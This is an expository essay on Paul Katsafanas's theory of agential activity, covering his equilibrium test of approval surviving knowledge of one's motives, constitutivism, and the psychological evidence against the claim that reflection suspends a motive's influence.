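# Katsafanas on Agential Activity: Approval of One's Action That Survives Knowledge of Its Motives

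## Actions that are more and less the agent's own

In the philosophy of action, agential activity is Paul Katsafanas's term for the agent's own contribution to producing what she does. Katsafanas, a philosopher at Boston University, holds that an agent is active in producing an action when she approves of it and would still approve if she knew more about the motives that led to it. By "motive" he means any psychological state that can cause action, such as a desire, an emotion or a mood. He also holds that everyone who acts reflectively, considering what to do and taking her answer to settle the matter, aims to be active in this sense. Part of his ethical theory depends on this second claim.

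Katsafanas's *Activity and Passivity in Reflective Agency* (2011) illustrates agential activity with three examples. Abe sees a shape in the dark and recoils from it. Bob drinks despite having decided not to. Claire decides to stay in and study, and does so.

Whether Claire, Abe and Bob acted at all is a separate question from whether Claire's actions were more her own than Abe's and Bob's were theirs. The philosophy of action usually starts with the first question, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives in Wittgenstein's version: if I raise my arm, and you take away the fact that my arm went up, what remains? The best-known answer is Donald Davidson's. Roughly, a bodily movement is an intentional action when a desire, together with a belief about how to satisfy it, both explains the movement and causes it. For example, Larry goes to the barber because he wants a haircut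 and thinks he can get one there.

It is hard to say whether Abe acts, on Davidson's account. If fright simply jerks him backwards, there may be no desire and belief of the right sort behind the movement, and so perhaps no action. Bob clearly acts. He wants a drink and believes that the glass in front of him holds one, and this desire and belief cause him to lift it. Claire's movement is also caused by a suitable desire and belief, so she acts too. Even if Davidson's account is entirely true, then, it does not distinguish Bob from Claire, since both act intentionally. The difference between them concerns a separate question about what makes some actions more fully the agent's own than others.

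An action can seem less the agent's own even when she has not broken a resolution. Katsafanas (2018), *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, contrasts a person who deliberately spurns someone with a person who avoids someone because of an anxiety she does not recognise. The anxious person may have a good explanation for why she took another staircase. Yet she seems to have played less of a part in her action than the person who meant the snub, apparently because she has not noticed her motive. Katsafanas's account fits this sort of case best.

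Other philosophers have drawn a similar line under various names. Harry Frankfurt wrote of identification, wholeheartedness and guidance. By guidance he meant that an agent's purpose must keep steering a movement while it happens, not merely set it off. Michael Bratman writes of self-governance, in which the attitudes that make up where a person stands guide what she does. Christine Korsgaard contrasts actions that come from the whole person with look-alikes that come from some part of her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* groups David Velleman with her because both consider having an author essential to an action. Katsafanas offers "agential activity" as the most general name for what all these writers are trying to capture. He grants that their terms have different connotations and that their analyses differ, but he thinks they share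 the idea that a person can be more or less active in producing her own actions.

Leffler (2016), in *The Foundations of Agency*, doubts that they share even that much, or at least thinks that Katsafanas has not shown it. The writers on the list may be discussing different things. Bob's case supports this doubt. He guides the glass to his lips as competently as Claire turns her pages, so he is as active as she is if activity is guidance in Frankfurt's sense, but not if activity is self-governance, because the drink goes against the stand he had decided to take. Leffler still thinks that the special contribution people sometimes make to their actions by steering them is worth explaining, but he prefers to call it "control". The choice of word matters because an account of what it takes to stand behind one's action could be right and still explain little about steering, and some of the objections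 to Katsafanas concern steering.

### Chess and the aim of an activity

Katsafanas wants to use agential activity for more than sorting cases. He is a constitutivist, so he hopes to justify some normative claims (claims about what people ought to do or have reason to do) from the nature of action itself. He usually introduces this idea with the example of chess.

Trying to reach checkmate is part of what makes an activity chess, so someone who moves the pieces according to the rules but makes no effort to reach it is not playing chess. Katsafanas, in *Constitutivism*, a chapter for *The Cambridge History of Philosophy*, adds that playing for a draw counts too, but leaves this out afterwards to keep his sentences manageable. Checkmate need not be a player's only aim, or the one that decides every move. She may also want to enjoy herself or teach her opponent something, and she may pass up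 a mate in two to try out a new strategy. But if she goes too far in putting other aims ahead of checkmate, she is no longer playing chess.

Katsafanas agrees that someone who plays to lose can truly be described as playing chess, but he says this description leaves too much out, as it would to say of a woman in a job interview that she is talking. On his view, the man is playing a variant of chess, or a more complicated version of it, in which a further aim modifies or overrules the aim of checkmate. This answer is ambiguous. If the man is playing a variant, he is no longer playing chess, and chess keeps its aim. If he is still playing chess, the aim must be present in some form even while he works against it, and it would be good to know in what form. The first option is cleaner, and it creates no problem in the case of a game.

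From the example Katsafanas takes two principles. The first says what it is for an activity to have an aim of this special kind:

A kind of attitude or event, A, **constitutively aims** at a goal, G, if and only if (i) every instance of A aims at G, and (ii) aiming at G is part of what makes an attitude or event an instance of A.

With chess-playing as A and checkmate as G, the two conditions describe the chess example. The second condition implies the first, and Katsafanas lists them separately only for clarity. His argument relies on the first, because he needs an aim that is always present; the second explains why it always is. "Aim" here has its ordinary sense of a goal or end. Singh, in *What's in an Aim?*, counts both Velleman and Katsafanas among the constitutivists who use the word this way.

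The second principle gets from aims to reasons:

**Success.** If X aims at G, G is a standard of success for X, and as such G generates normative reasons for action.

If moving my rook would bring me closer to checkmate, I have a reason to move it, and if the move would endanger my chances, I have a reason not to. Katsafanas's wording of the principle has changed slightly. Judging by the version that Robertson (2017) quotes in *Rescuing Nietzsche from Constitutivism*, the principle in *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (Katsafanas 2013) covered only the standard of success, and Katsafanas argued separately that aims provide reasons. By 2018 the principle included the claim about reasons.

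Success applies to every aim, so having an aim is enough to give an agent a reason. If Nolan aims at eating cake and Franny does not, Nolan has a reason that Franny lacks. Likewise, if Bob aims at a drink, he has a reason to take it. Katsafanas accepts that an alcoholic who aims at another drink has a reason to take it, but adds that the man's other aims may outweigh that reason. Anyone who finds even this too generous will want to resist Success, as some philosophers do. They hold that an aim gives you reasons only if you had reason to adopt it.

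Unlike Nolan's aim, you cannot drop a constitutive aim and continue the activity. You can stop caring about enjoyment in the middle of a chess game and keep playing, but if you stop caring about checkmate, you are no longer playing, and the reasons that came with that aim lapse. If action itself had a constitutive aim, you could escape it only by ceasing to act, for instance by falling asleep, so the reasons that came with it would hold for everyone who does anything at all.

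Katsafanas imagines a man, Allen, who has every motive for murdering his uncle (past slights, an inheritance) and none against it. Most people want to say that Allen still has a reason not to do it. It is hard to see where this reason could come from if reasons depend on a person's motives, or how it could move him if they do not. An aim that Allen has simply because he acts promises a way out of this old difficulty, because it would belong to his own psychology and yet not be up to him. Whether any such aim counts against murder is a further question, and constitutivists disagree about how much morality they can derive from action.

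Action can have an aim without everyone achieving it. Someone who loses at chess has still played it, because she tried to win. In the same way, an agent could aim at agential activity each time she considers what to do, and fail to achieve it.

### Which aim?

Chess has rules and a way of winning, but it is far less obvious that brushing one's teeth and robbing a convenience store share an aim. Constitutivists disagree about what that aim could be.

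People know what they are doing without having to watch themselves do it. Velleman explains this by a standing desire to know what one is doing, which inclines a person to form expectations about her own behaviour and then to act as she expects. Someone who knows she wants coffee pours herself a cup instead of tipping the pot down the sink, because she would not understand herself if she tipped it out. On his view, action therefore aims at self-understanding.

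Korsgaard starts from the idea that an action belongs to the agent as a unified whole. An agent needs a principle to choose among competing motives, and Korsgaard argues that only Kant's Categorical Imperative, the demand that one act on principles that could hold as universal laws, completely unifies the agent. She therefore holds that action has a constitutive principle, rather than a constitutive aim as Velleman does. Because this principle is already normative, she does not need Success.

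Katsafanas thinks both arguments go wrong in the same place. A constitutivist has to begin from a conception of action thin enough for nearly everyone to accept, or the result is uninteresting. If you define driving as operating a vehicle while obeying the traffic laws, you can easily show that drivers have reason to stop at red lights, but only because you built that into the definition. Velleman's starting point is thin enough, and it supports the claim that every action involves a desire for some self-knowledge. But he also concludes that people have more reason to do what gives them more self-knowledge, and Katsafanas argues that this requires a desire for as much of it as possible. Silk, in a review of *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*, disagrees, noting that a horror film aims at being scary, and the scarier the better, without aiming at some maximum of scariness. That seems right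 about horror films, but it does not show that the desire in Velleman's argument is of the same kind. A person can want to know something about quantum physics and be satisfied with a popular book.

Katsafanas's own theory gives action two constitutive aims. The first is agential activity, which he analyses as "equilibrium", an approval of one's action that further knowledge of its motives would not undermine. The second, which he takes from Nietzsche and calls will to power, is the aim of encountering and overcoming resistance in the pursuit of one's ends. He calls the whole theory Nietzschean constitutivism because of the second aim, but the label can mislead, since the argument for the first aim does not use Nietzsche's psychology.

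Katsafanas's argument for will to power starts from drives, which on his reading of Nietzsche are motives that seek a characteristic activity and treat particular objects only as occasions for it. His argument for agential activity, which he describes as roughly Kantian, starts instead from what a person commits herself to when she deliberates and takes the outcome to settle what she will do. Someone who thinks there are no drives in this sense, as Leffler does, therefore has an objection to will to power but so far none to agential activity. Katsafanas also claims that will to power is an aim of action in general, whereas agential activity is an aim of reflective action.

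If anything, the argument for the will to power depends on the aim of agential activity. Part of that argument is that the will to power figures in the etiology, the causal history, of everything people do, so nobody's approval of her actions could be stable if she could not live with it. This step assumes that people aim at stable approval. Agential activity needs the will to power only to provide more guidance about how to act. Katsafanas concedes that agential activity provides very little by itself, because it places no limits on the grounds of a person's approval. This is a weakness in a foundation for ethics, but arguably not in an account of what makes an action somebody's own.

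The 2018 handbook chapter, a survey of constitutivist theories, states the account most briefly, in a single numbered sentence. The 2013 book gives the full statement. After four chapters on constitutivism in general and on Velleman and Korsgaard, it turns to Katsafanas's own view, with about thirty-five pages on agential activity and slightly more on will to power. The book builds on two 2011 papers. "Deriving Ethics from Action", in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, presents the Nietzschean version of constitutivism. "Activity and Passivity in Reflective Agency", in *Oxford Studies in Metaethics*, contains the Abe, Bob and Claire examples and is mostly critical. Katsafanas argues at length against the most natural explanation of why Claire is the active one of the three, that she deliberated, and suggests his new model of activity only at the end.

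## Why deliberating does not make an action the agent's own

Many philosophers have held, in one form or another, that Claire is more active than Abe and Bob because her action resulted from her own deliberation.

The idea owes most to Kant. In *Nietzsche and Kant on the Will*, Katsafanas (2014) sets out a version that many contemporary Kantians accept. On this view, an animal's desires move it directly, but a person can step back from her desires and ask whether to act on them. A desire moves her only when she adopts it into her "maxim", the principle on which she acts. The Kant scholar Marcia Baron writes that an incentive can move us "only if we let it". Katsafanas attributes this view to Kantians rather than to Kant himself, since some scholars think that for Kant, motives do in some sense determine choice.

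On the Kantian picture a person reflects, then decides, then carries out her decision. Katsafanas finds a different claim about causes at each of these stages, and in the 2011 paper he argues that philosophers have often run the claims together:

**Suspension.** By reflecting on her motives for doing something, an agent suspends their influence.

**Inclination.** Motives incline a deliberating agent without necessitating her choice. With the same motives, she could have chosen something else.

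**Choice.** Typically, if I can do either of two things and I choose one of them, I do the one I chose.

Katsafanas accepts careful versions of Inclination and Choice but rejects Suspension. He takes the word "suspend" from Locke, who wrote that the mind has a power to suspend "the execution and satisfaction" of its desires while it examines them. Locke's claim sounds weaker than the Kantian one, because I can hold off from acting on a desire, as everybody sometimes does, while it still affects how I think about whether to act on it.

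### Why Katsafanas keeps Choice and Inclination

Choice is a modest claim, and the word "typically" allows for cases like Bob's. To deny it, you would have to think that conscious decisions generally make no difference to what people do. Brian Leiter attributes roughly this view to Nietzsche, who on his reading thought that the experience of willing is not a reliable guide to what causes our actions. Katsafanas disagrees with this reading, partly because Nietzsche also thought that people can change what a feeling inclines them to do by consciously reinterpreting it.

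Inclination is compatible with determinism because, as Katsafanas points out, something other than a person's motives could determine her choice. Suppose that two guests want equally badly to leave a dull party, and that one of them remembers promising to help clear up. She stays and the other goes. Their motives may have been the same a minute earlier, and their choices may still have had sufficient causes.

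There is also a Kantian argument for both claims, which starts from what it is like to deliberate. While Claire is asking herself whether to study, she cannot treat her wish to go out as having already settled the matter. If she did, she would be predicting her evening instead of deciding how to spend it. She can notice the wish and give it some weight, but whether to act on it stays open until she answers. She also has to suppose that her answer will make a difference, or there would be no point in working one out. So anyone who deliberates takes herself to be choosing in a way that her motives do not settle, and takes her choice to settle what she does. (Katsafanas later uses the same argument to show that reflective action has an aim.)

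By itself this argument shows only how Claire must regard herself. A man who does not know that his door is locked can deliberate about leaving the room, and while deliberating he must regard leaving as open to him, but he is wrong. Katsafanas therefore needs another reason to think that Inclination is true. He cannot use the Kantians' reason, because it depends on Suspension. They argue that motives do not necessitate my choice because I can suspend their influence by reflecting. Katsafanas instead takes from Nietzsche the idea that conscious thought gradually redirects a person's feelings. Thinking can then affect what she does even if she never gets free of her motives while she thinks.

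Now suppose that Choice and Inclination are true and Suspension is false. Claire is nervous about the people she would meet if she went out, and her nervousness makes the exam seem closer than it is and the party seem sillier. She reflects, finds that she has good reason to study, and chooses to. Her choice caused her action, and her nervousness did not necessitate the choice, since she might have remembered that she enjoyed the last party. Yet it is hard to see what her deliberating has added to her part in the action, since her nervousness still led to it, though less directly than Abe's fright led to his.

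Someone who thinks that deliberation makes Claire active has to say that it gave her some independence from her motives, so that the choice came from her and not from them. Suspension supplies that independence, so Katsafanas calls it the crucial claim of the three and thinks that the traditional accounts of agential activity fail without it. Perhaps it counts for something that Claire considered more than Abe did, but not for much if her nervousness determined which considerations came to mind and how much weight they had.

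### Forces and influences

Suspension seems obvious if you think of motives as forces that push an agent, who either gives way or resists. If Bob wants a drink but stops to think, he has not given in, at least for the moment. Reflection then seems to keep the desire from moving him while he decides what to do about it.

But a motive can also work by changing how things seem to the person who has it. It can affect what stands out to her, how she describes her situation and how she reasons about it. Katsafanas's main example is a jealous man, whom he compares to Othello.

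The jealous man notices details that hardly anyone else would, such as Sarah coming home a few minutes late, getting off the phone rather quickly the night before, and seeming a bit withdrawn. He sees the phone call as furtive and the lateness as suspicious, descriptions that already contain an accusation. When he reasons about these details, he keeps returning to them, gives them too much weight, and draws conclusions they do not support.

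Suppose he now does what the Kantian recommends, stepping back from his jealousy and asking whether there is any reason to act on it. He finds many reasons, since his anger would have been justified if the call had really been furtive and the lateness suspicious. He still sees the evidence as a jealous man sees it, so he concludes that he is right, even though he has not yielded to an impulse and may even have struggled against his jealousy. Katsafanas remarks that Othello does not suffer from too little deliberation about the grounds for his jealousy.

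People usually discover this kind of influence afterwards. Looking back on a quarrel, a man may feel that he never decided to indulge his jealousy, and that his mistake was treating a few minutes' delay as a reason for rage. The influence is harder to notice at the time because jealousy affects the judgement he would use to detect it.

A Kantian could say that the jealous man did not reflect properly, and that if he had reflected on all the ways his jealousy was influencing him, he would have stopped its influence. But if reflection counts as proper only when it stops the motive's influence, Suspension is true by definition, and a person who has deliberated carefully still cannot tell whether she has reflected properly. Russell's *Self-Opacity, Human Agency, and Ethics* (2017) gives a more radical answer to the call for better reflection. It finds the picture of the agent who steps back,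 scrutinises and decides both too "managerial" and too lucid, and argues that some opacity to oneself is a permanent part of being human, and sometimes a good one. Katsafanas does not go that far. He gives up the idea that reflecting frees you from your motives, but he still thinks it matters whether you could live with knowing them.

### The psychological evidence

Jealousy is a vivid example but may be a special case, so Katsafanas also cites four lines of experimental work, some of which have held up better than others.

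In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published what psychologists now call the disease problem, in which they asked 152 people to imagine an outbreak that threatened to kill 600 and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was the choice of 72%. Another 155 people chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

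The result has held up, though the effect is smaller than it first seemed. In spring 2020, when the pandemic had made the story realistic, Rachev, Han and colleagues gave the problem to 88,181 people in 47 countries (*Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, 2021). The effect of wording was 0.69 on Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size on which 0.5 is conventionally considered medium. A 2014 project that repeated the experiment in 36 samples found 0.60.

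Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, is an exception. He asked 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020 to choose a COVID policy for their own state, and the gap between the two wordings was only about 5 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. But he also compares his result with eleven other estimates from that year, most of which are at least as large as the 2014 one, though none matches the original. His own version repeated the figure of 600 in the wording about lives saved, which may have made it easier to see that the options were equivalent.

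David Mandel suggested that the effect comes from ambiguous wording, since "200 people will be saved" may be read as "at least 200 people will be saved." Joe and Leif (2013) reran the experiment to test this in *Exactly*, a post on the blog Data Colada, and found that the effect persists with precise wording. The two wordings may still lead people to different guesses about what the problem leaves unsaid, in which case they may not be reasoning badly.

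A more serious limitation for Katsafanas's purposes is that the experimenter supplies the description in the disease problem. The results therefore show that people choose differently when given different descriptions of the same options, but not that their motives led them to either description. Rachev and colleagues did find a larger effect among people who reported more stress or more worry about the virus. But these associations were tiny, with standardised coefficients of 0.04 and 0.08, and a survey of this kind cannot show that worry was the cause.

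The experiments on effort and distance were meant to show that a person's condition can affect what she sees. Katsafanas credits the finding to Witt, Proffitt and Epstein (2004), but the best-known version comes from Proffitt, Stefanucci and colleagues (2003). In *The role of effort in perceiving distance*, they reported that people wearing a heavy backpack judge distances to be greater, and concluded that people perceive space partly in terms of the effort needed to cross it.

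This is now the weakest part of his evidence. If an experimenter hands you a heavy backpack and asks how far away something is, you may well guess what she hopes to find. In *Demand Characteristics, Not Effort*, Russell and Durgin (2008) gave some people a heavy backpack and described it as part of the virtual-reality equipment, and it made no difference to their judgements of distance. Only women who wore it without that explanation gave higher estimates. Durgin, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Who Is Being Deceived?*, found the same pattern with the steepness of hills. People who believed that the backpack had some other purpose gave the same estimates as people without one, and the steepest estimates came from those who had guessed its purpose and thought it had affected them. After a later study on a real outdoor hill, Durgin and others again concluded that the social situation, rather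 than the load, may be mainly responsible.

*Manipulation of expended effort and intent does not affect estimates of slant* reports another attempt, in which the researchers assigned different people to different levels of effort and controlled for what participants might guess. They found no effect on estimates of steepness or distance. The literature as a whole still suggests that effort raises the distances people report, but researchers dispute whether people see the distance differently or only answer differently.

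The backpack experiment does not help Katsafanas even if the wish to please the experimenter, which is also a motive, affected people's judgements. A participant who gives the answer she thinks the experimenter wants may know that she is doing so, whereas to the jealous man the phone call simply looks furtive. A backpack is not itself a motive, even in Katsafanas's wide sense, although dread of the climb might be one.

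The studies of memory come closer to what he needs. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong (1990) led students to believe that either extraverts or introverts were more successful, then asked them to recall things they had done. The students tended to remember more occasions when they had shown the desirable trait. Kaufmann, Sojo and colleagues found this again in *Implicit and explicit Motivated Self-Perception as hypothesis-driven self-construal*, where 127 undergraduates read a short summary of an invented study. Those who read that introversion leads to success recalled a larger share of introverted memories than those who read the same about extraversion. They also rated themselves as slightly more introverted, though this difference was only marginal.

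The sample of psychology students is modest, but the 1990 work included a useful check. When students read that a trait helped people succeed as police officers, a career that interested few of them, they agreed that the trait was desirable but did not come to see more of it in themselves. So it seems to matter that the student wants the trait for herself, not only that somebody has praised it. What she wants affects which parts of her past she remembers when she asks what she is like.

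Kunda's (1990) explanation of such results in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* fits the jealous man well. People who want to reach a certain conclusion usually try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and they believe it only if they succeed. But they do not realise that their wish affects which memories and rules of inference they use, so they keep an "illusion of objectivity". A different wish might have led the same person to justify the opposite conclusion just as sincerely.

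Psychologists still accept that motivated reasoning occurs. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) review the field and think its main concepts are sound, but they say it is still unclear how to tell whether a given bias comes from what a person wants or from something else. Critics raised this problem in the 1970s, arguing that someone who draws a flattering conclusion may find it more plausible because of what she already believed about herself. If that explains some of the results, those results are evidence that prior beliefs affect reflection, which nobody doubts, but not that motives do.

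Suspension, as Katsafanas states it, concerns motives that the agent is reflecting on. The students in the memory experiments were not examining their wish to be successful, and nobody in the disease problem was examining an aversion to loss. A defender of Suspension could therefore accept all of these findings without giving it up.

Kunda's review bears on this reply in its discussion of people who are trying hard to be accurate. Experimenters usually bring this about by telling participants that they will have to justify their judgements to others. Such people rely less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, so careful thought does remove some distortions, but not all. In several studies, urging people to be accurate did not reduce the bias in question, and in one it made the bias worse, because those who thought harder gave more weight to irrelevant information. Philip Tetlock found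 that participants judged the evidence better if they learned before seeing it that they would have to justify their judgements, but not if they learned this after seeing the evidence, even though they had not yet made their judgements. The jealous man is in a somewhat similar position to this second group, because he starts to reflect when he has already seen the phone call as furtive.

Tversky and Kahneman compared the appeal of the disease problem's two wordings to perceptual illusions, which persist after you learn how they work. But Rachev and colleagues found a smaller framing effect among the 6,946 participants who recognised the problem than among those who did not, so knowing about an influence may weaken it.

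I think we can still reject Suspension without the backpack studies, and probably without any of the experiments. It is a general claim about what happens when people reflect on their motives, and the jealous man is a counterexample of a kind most people have met or been. The experiments could support Katsafanas's further claim that reflection *typically* fails to suspend a motive's influence, but they are rather weak evidence for it, since none of them measured how often this happens.

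A weaker version of Suspension, on which reflecting on a motive often reduces its influence, would not show that deliberating is enough to make Claire active. It would imply that people who deliberate are often less controlled by their motives than people who do not, which is believable. But whether Claire was active would also depend on whether reflecting had reduced her motives' influence on this occasion, and she cannot tell that just from the fact that she deliberated.

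### The anorectic and the manager

Two further cases put more pressure on the traditional view, because the people in them deliberate so well.

Katsafanas takes one counterexample from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. An anorectic is hungry and considers whether to eat. She takes her hunger into account, concludes that she should not eat, and sticks to her decision with more self-control than most dieters have. If deliberating and then acting on your decision were enough to make you active, she would be as good an example as Claire, and possibly a better one, since her decision was harder to carry out.

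Hardly anyone wants to say this about her, and the idea of motives as influences explains why. Her illness might affect each step of her thinking. She notices a fold of skin that nobody else would see. An ordinary lunch strikes her as greedy, and her hunger as a test she can pass. When she steps back and asks whether her wish to be thinner is a good reason to skip the meal, thinness already seems to her to matter more than almost anything, so her reflection leads her to act on the wish.

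A Kantian might set the anorectic aside because she is ill and her capacity to reflect has broken down. Tom is harder to set aside. He is a manager deciding which of his employees to promote, and he dislikes one of the candidates. Being conscientious, he knows that he should not let this count. He goes through the records, compares the candidates' strengths and asks himself whether he is being fair. Yet he remembers the disliked candidate's missed deadline more readily than the other's, and he sees arrogance where he would see confidence in someone he liked. He promotes the other candidate and can give respectable reasons for it.

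Tom is not ill, and he experiences nothing like Bob's struggle with the glass. He did more than most managers would to guard against his dislike, and doing so may have made him surer of a judgement that the dislike had affected. He and the anorectic would both fail Katsafanas's test if they would stop approving of their actions once they learned how their motives had shaped their reasoning.

Recent work on how anorexia feels to patients supports part of this and complicates the rest. In *Anorexia nervosa*, Evans collects reports from patients in the early phase, when they do not yet think anything is wrong. One recalled, "I had control, was on top of the situation." Patients describe restricting food as an achievement and proof of willpower. The research Evans reviews gives a different account of the same behaviour.

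The psychiatrist B. Timothy Walsh models anorexia as a habit. A person starts dieting to lose weight and, after long enough, does it without much effort, whether or not it still serves that purpose. In a study by Coniglio and colleagues (2017), the strength of the habit was a better predictor of how much patients restricted their food than effortful restraint was. A rival model, which may be compatible with Walsh's, compares anorexia to addiction, on which cues such as photographs of thin bodies gain more and more power over what the person does.

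If either model is right, patients feel that they are exerting their will when it has little to do with their behaviour. On Evans's explanation, people's sense of being in control comes partly from bodily feedback and partly from an inference based on how well their behaviour fits their intentions. Habitual actions provide only faint feedback, and the anorexic's behaviour fits her intentions perfectly, since she still wants to be thin. So she reasonably but falsely concludes that her willpower is behind it. Evans calls this "illusory willfulness", and admits to having no straightforward way of telling whether the mistake lies in the feeling itself or in the judgement based on it.

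Evans's diagnosis differs from the one Katsafanas needs. In Katsafanas's treatment of such cases, the motive works through the anorectic's deliberation, and her choice causes her to go without food. In Evans's account, once the illness has taken hold, her deliberation may hardly be a cause, because the habit would have produced the same result. That is a problem for Choice rather than for Suspension. As long as she chooses not to eat, she does what she chooses, and she cannot tell from her experience that the choice makes no difference.

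When patients choose differently, they tend to find out that they can't act on the choice. One patient in a study by Hope and colleagues (2013) had always thought she could easily eat more if she wanted to. "But when I came to try to do that I couldn't," she said.

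## The test: would approval survive knowledge of the motives?

Suppose that Amy is hungry and makes herself a sandwich. Her hunger brings lunch to mind halfway through an email, makes the bread smell better, and makes half past eleven seem a sensible time to stop work. It influences her thinking much as jealousy influences the jealous man's. But if somebody explained this to her, she probably wouldn't mind, because she sees nothing wrong with eating out of hunger.

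Now suppose Amy comes home just as hungry the next evening and shouts at her flatmate about a dirty pan. She thinks she is standing up for a fair division of the housework, and she is glad to have said something at last. In fact, her hunger made the pan look like an insult. If she found that out, she would wish she had eaten first and kept quiet.

Hunger influences Amy on both occasions without her noticing, and she may have thought harder about the pan than about the sandwich. So neither deliberation nor freedom from influence explains why the sandwich seems more her own doing than the shouting. Katsafanas's explanation is that her approval of the sandwich would survive the truth about her motives and her approval of the shouting would not. His 2013 book has a name for each condition. In words close to those that Leffler quotes from it, with "A" standing for any kind of action, they are:

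**Equilibrium.** The agent A's and approves of her A-ing. Further knowledge of the motives in A's etiology would not undermine this approval.

**Disequilibrium.** The agent A's and approves of her A-ing, but if she knew more about the motives behind it, she would no longer approve.

Some agents are in neither condition. Bob, who drinks despite having decided not to, presumably disapproves of his drinking while he does it. He is passive for a simpler reason than Amy is with the pan, since he has no approval for further knowledge to undermine. Similarly, a man might leave a party early because he noticed that his hosts were tired, yet reproach himself for being unsociable. He would be pleased to learn his real motive, but he is not in equilibrium because he does not approve of leaving when he leaves. Katsafanas requires both that the agent approve now and that she would still approve if she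 knew more about her motives.

Katsafanas uses no symbols here, but a few make the structure easier to see. Let *a* be the action, *V* the agent's values, *B* what she believes about the motives behind the action, and *M* the truth about those motives. Write App(*a*, *V*, *B*) for "an agent with values *V* and beliefs *B* about her motives approves of *a*". Then:

- Equilibrium: App(*a*, *V*, *B*) and App(*a*, *V*, *M*).
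- Disequilibrium: App(*a*, *V*, *B*) but not App(*a*, *V*, *M*).

The second term differs from the first only in that *M* replaces *B*. It is a counterfactual, a claim about how things would be if something were different. Philosophers usually assess such claims by considering the closest possible world, which differs from the actual one only as much as the supposition requires. Here the supposition is that Amy knows the truth about her motives. Her flatmate, the pan, her views on housework and her hunger all stay as they were. The question is whether she would approve of the shouting, not whether she would still have shouted. A pianist who became aware of every motive behind his playing, for example, might stumble over the next bar and still approve of the performance completely.

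*M* has to include how the agent's motives influenced the action, as well as what those motives were. Tom, the manager who passed over an employee he disliked, already knew about the dislike, but he did not know that it had made the employee's confidence look like arrogance. If *M* only listed his motives, he would have nothing left to learn and would pass the test. Katsafanas's chapter for *The Cambridge History of Philosophy* supports this wider reading, since it refers to further information about "the way in which the action is motivated".

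### Applying the test

*V* must be the values the agent had when she acted. Suppose a woman remembers spending a year's pocket money on stickers when she was eight, and now thinks it was a waste. She disapproves because she has come to care about other things, not because she has discovered anything about her motives. If her present values decided whether she was active, nearly everything people do in childhood would count as passive, along with much of what they do before a religious conversion or a change of politics. Whether someone was active would also depend on what she came to care about years later.

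This rule can be hard to apply because learning about a motive sometimes changes a person's values. Suppose a man campaigns for higher taxes on the rich out of what he thinks is love of equality, then discovers that he envies them. If he already believed that one should not attack people out of envy, the discovery undermines his approval by the values he already held, and he was passive. But if the discovery puts him off equality altogether, he is judging the campaign by values he did not have when he joined it. To find out whether he was active, we would have to know what he would have thought of his envy while he still cared about equality, and he may no longer be a good judge of that.

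New facts about consequences do not count either. At a dinner, Dan teases a friend about her driving, not knowing that she had a bad accident that week, and she leaves the table in tears. Dan immediately wishes he had said nothing. He no longer approves of the remark, but he has learned only what it did to her. If he had learned instead that his motive was to make people laugh, he would still have approved. So he was active in making the remark, even though it was a bad one.

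A second Dan makes the same remark because he resents his friend's promotion, and he would be ashamed to know it. He is passive, and he would have been just as passive if she had laughed. He might discover his resentment through a consequence of the remark, by noticing that he was slightly pleased when she cried. The test is still whether knowing his motive would be enough by itself to end his approval.

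The definitions also concern approval of the action, and an agent can disapprove of a motive while still approving of the action. Sally serves lunch at a soup kitchen every Saturday and believes she does it out of concern for the people who come. Suppose she does, but also because she enjoys feeling superior to her friends, who spend their Saturdays shopping. She would be embarrassed to learn this and might resolve to be less smug. But she would still think that the people in the queue needed lunch and that it was right to give it to them. She is active because she would still approve of serving lunch despite disapproving of her smugness.

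This depends on Sally's caring mainly about the lunches. Another volunteer might care more about the purity of her own heart and approve of her Saturdays only as acts of pure kindness. Finding out about her smugness would end that approval, because her Saturdays were not what she had approved of. The two women do the same work from the same mixture of motives, but only Sally is active. That sounds odd, but it fits the account's general idea that being active depends on how a person relates to her motives, not on which motives she has.

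Silk uses the same distinction between an action and its motive against another part of Katsafanas's theory. He describes someone who follows Nietzsche's ideal of *amor fati*, the love of one's fate. Such a person might affirm an action that came from *ressentiment*, Nietzsche's word for the festering resentment of the powerless, and still reject the *ressentiment* itself. On Silk's reconstruction, Katsafanas argues in the 2013 book that because will to power is part of what causes every action, whoever acts is committed to approving of will to power. This does not follow if Sally can approve of serving lunch without approving of her smugness. Her case does not affect the more cautious claim that a person's approval is stable only if she can live with will to power, since Sally can live with her smugness. That claim is weaker, though, because being able to live with something is less than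 valuing it.

The definitions don't require the action to be good. Suppose a sociopath swindles an old man out of his savings. He wants the money and enjoys the deception, knows both of these things about himself, and is pleased with what he did. Learning more about his motives would not change his approval, so he is in equilibrium, and as active as Claire was when she stayed in to study. Katsafanas accepts such results, since he grants that we can learn nothing about the basis of a person's approval from the aim of agential activity alone. For Korsgaard, by contrast, the swindler's action is defective as an action, because its principle could not completely unify him.

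Katsafanas seems to be right about this case. If anything is the swindler's own doing, the swindle is, and the people who blame him for it assume so. Comparing him with a swindler who has scruples is more troubling. The second man tells himself that he is only taking back what the old man once cheated out of others, and he would be ashamed to find that he was simply greedy. By this test he is passive, but he would have been active if he had been a worse person, because a person with few values has few standards that his motives could fail to meet.

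Silk mentions the philosopher Susan Wolf's character JoJo, who wholeheartedly shares the sadistic values of his father, a dictator. Silk is concerned with what JoJo has reason to do, but JoJo is also a good case for the test. He passes it when he acts on those values with a clear view of his motives. His upbringing explains why he has the values but is not itself one of his motives, and the test leaves his values as they are.

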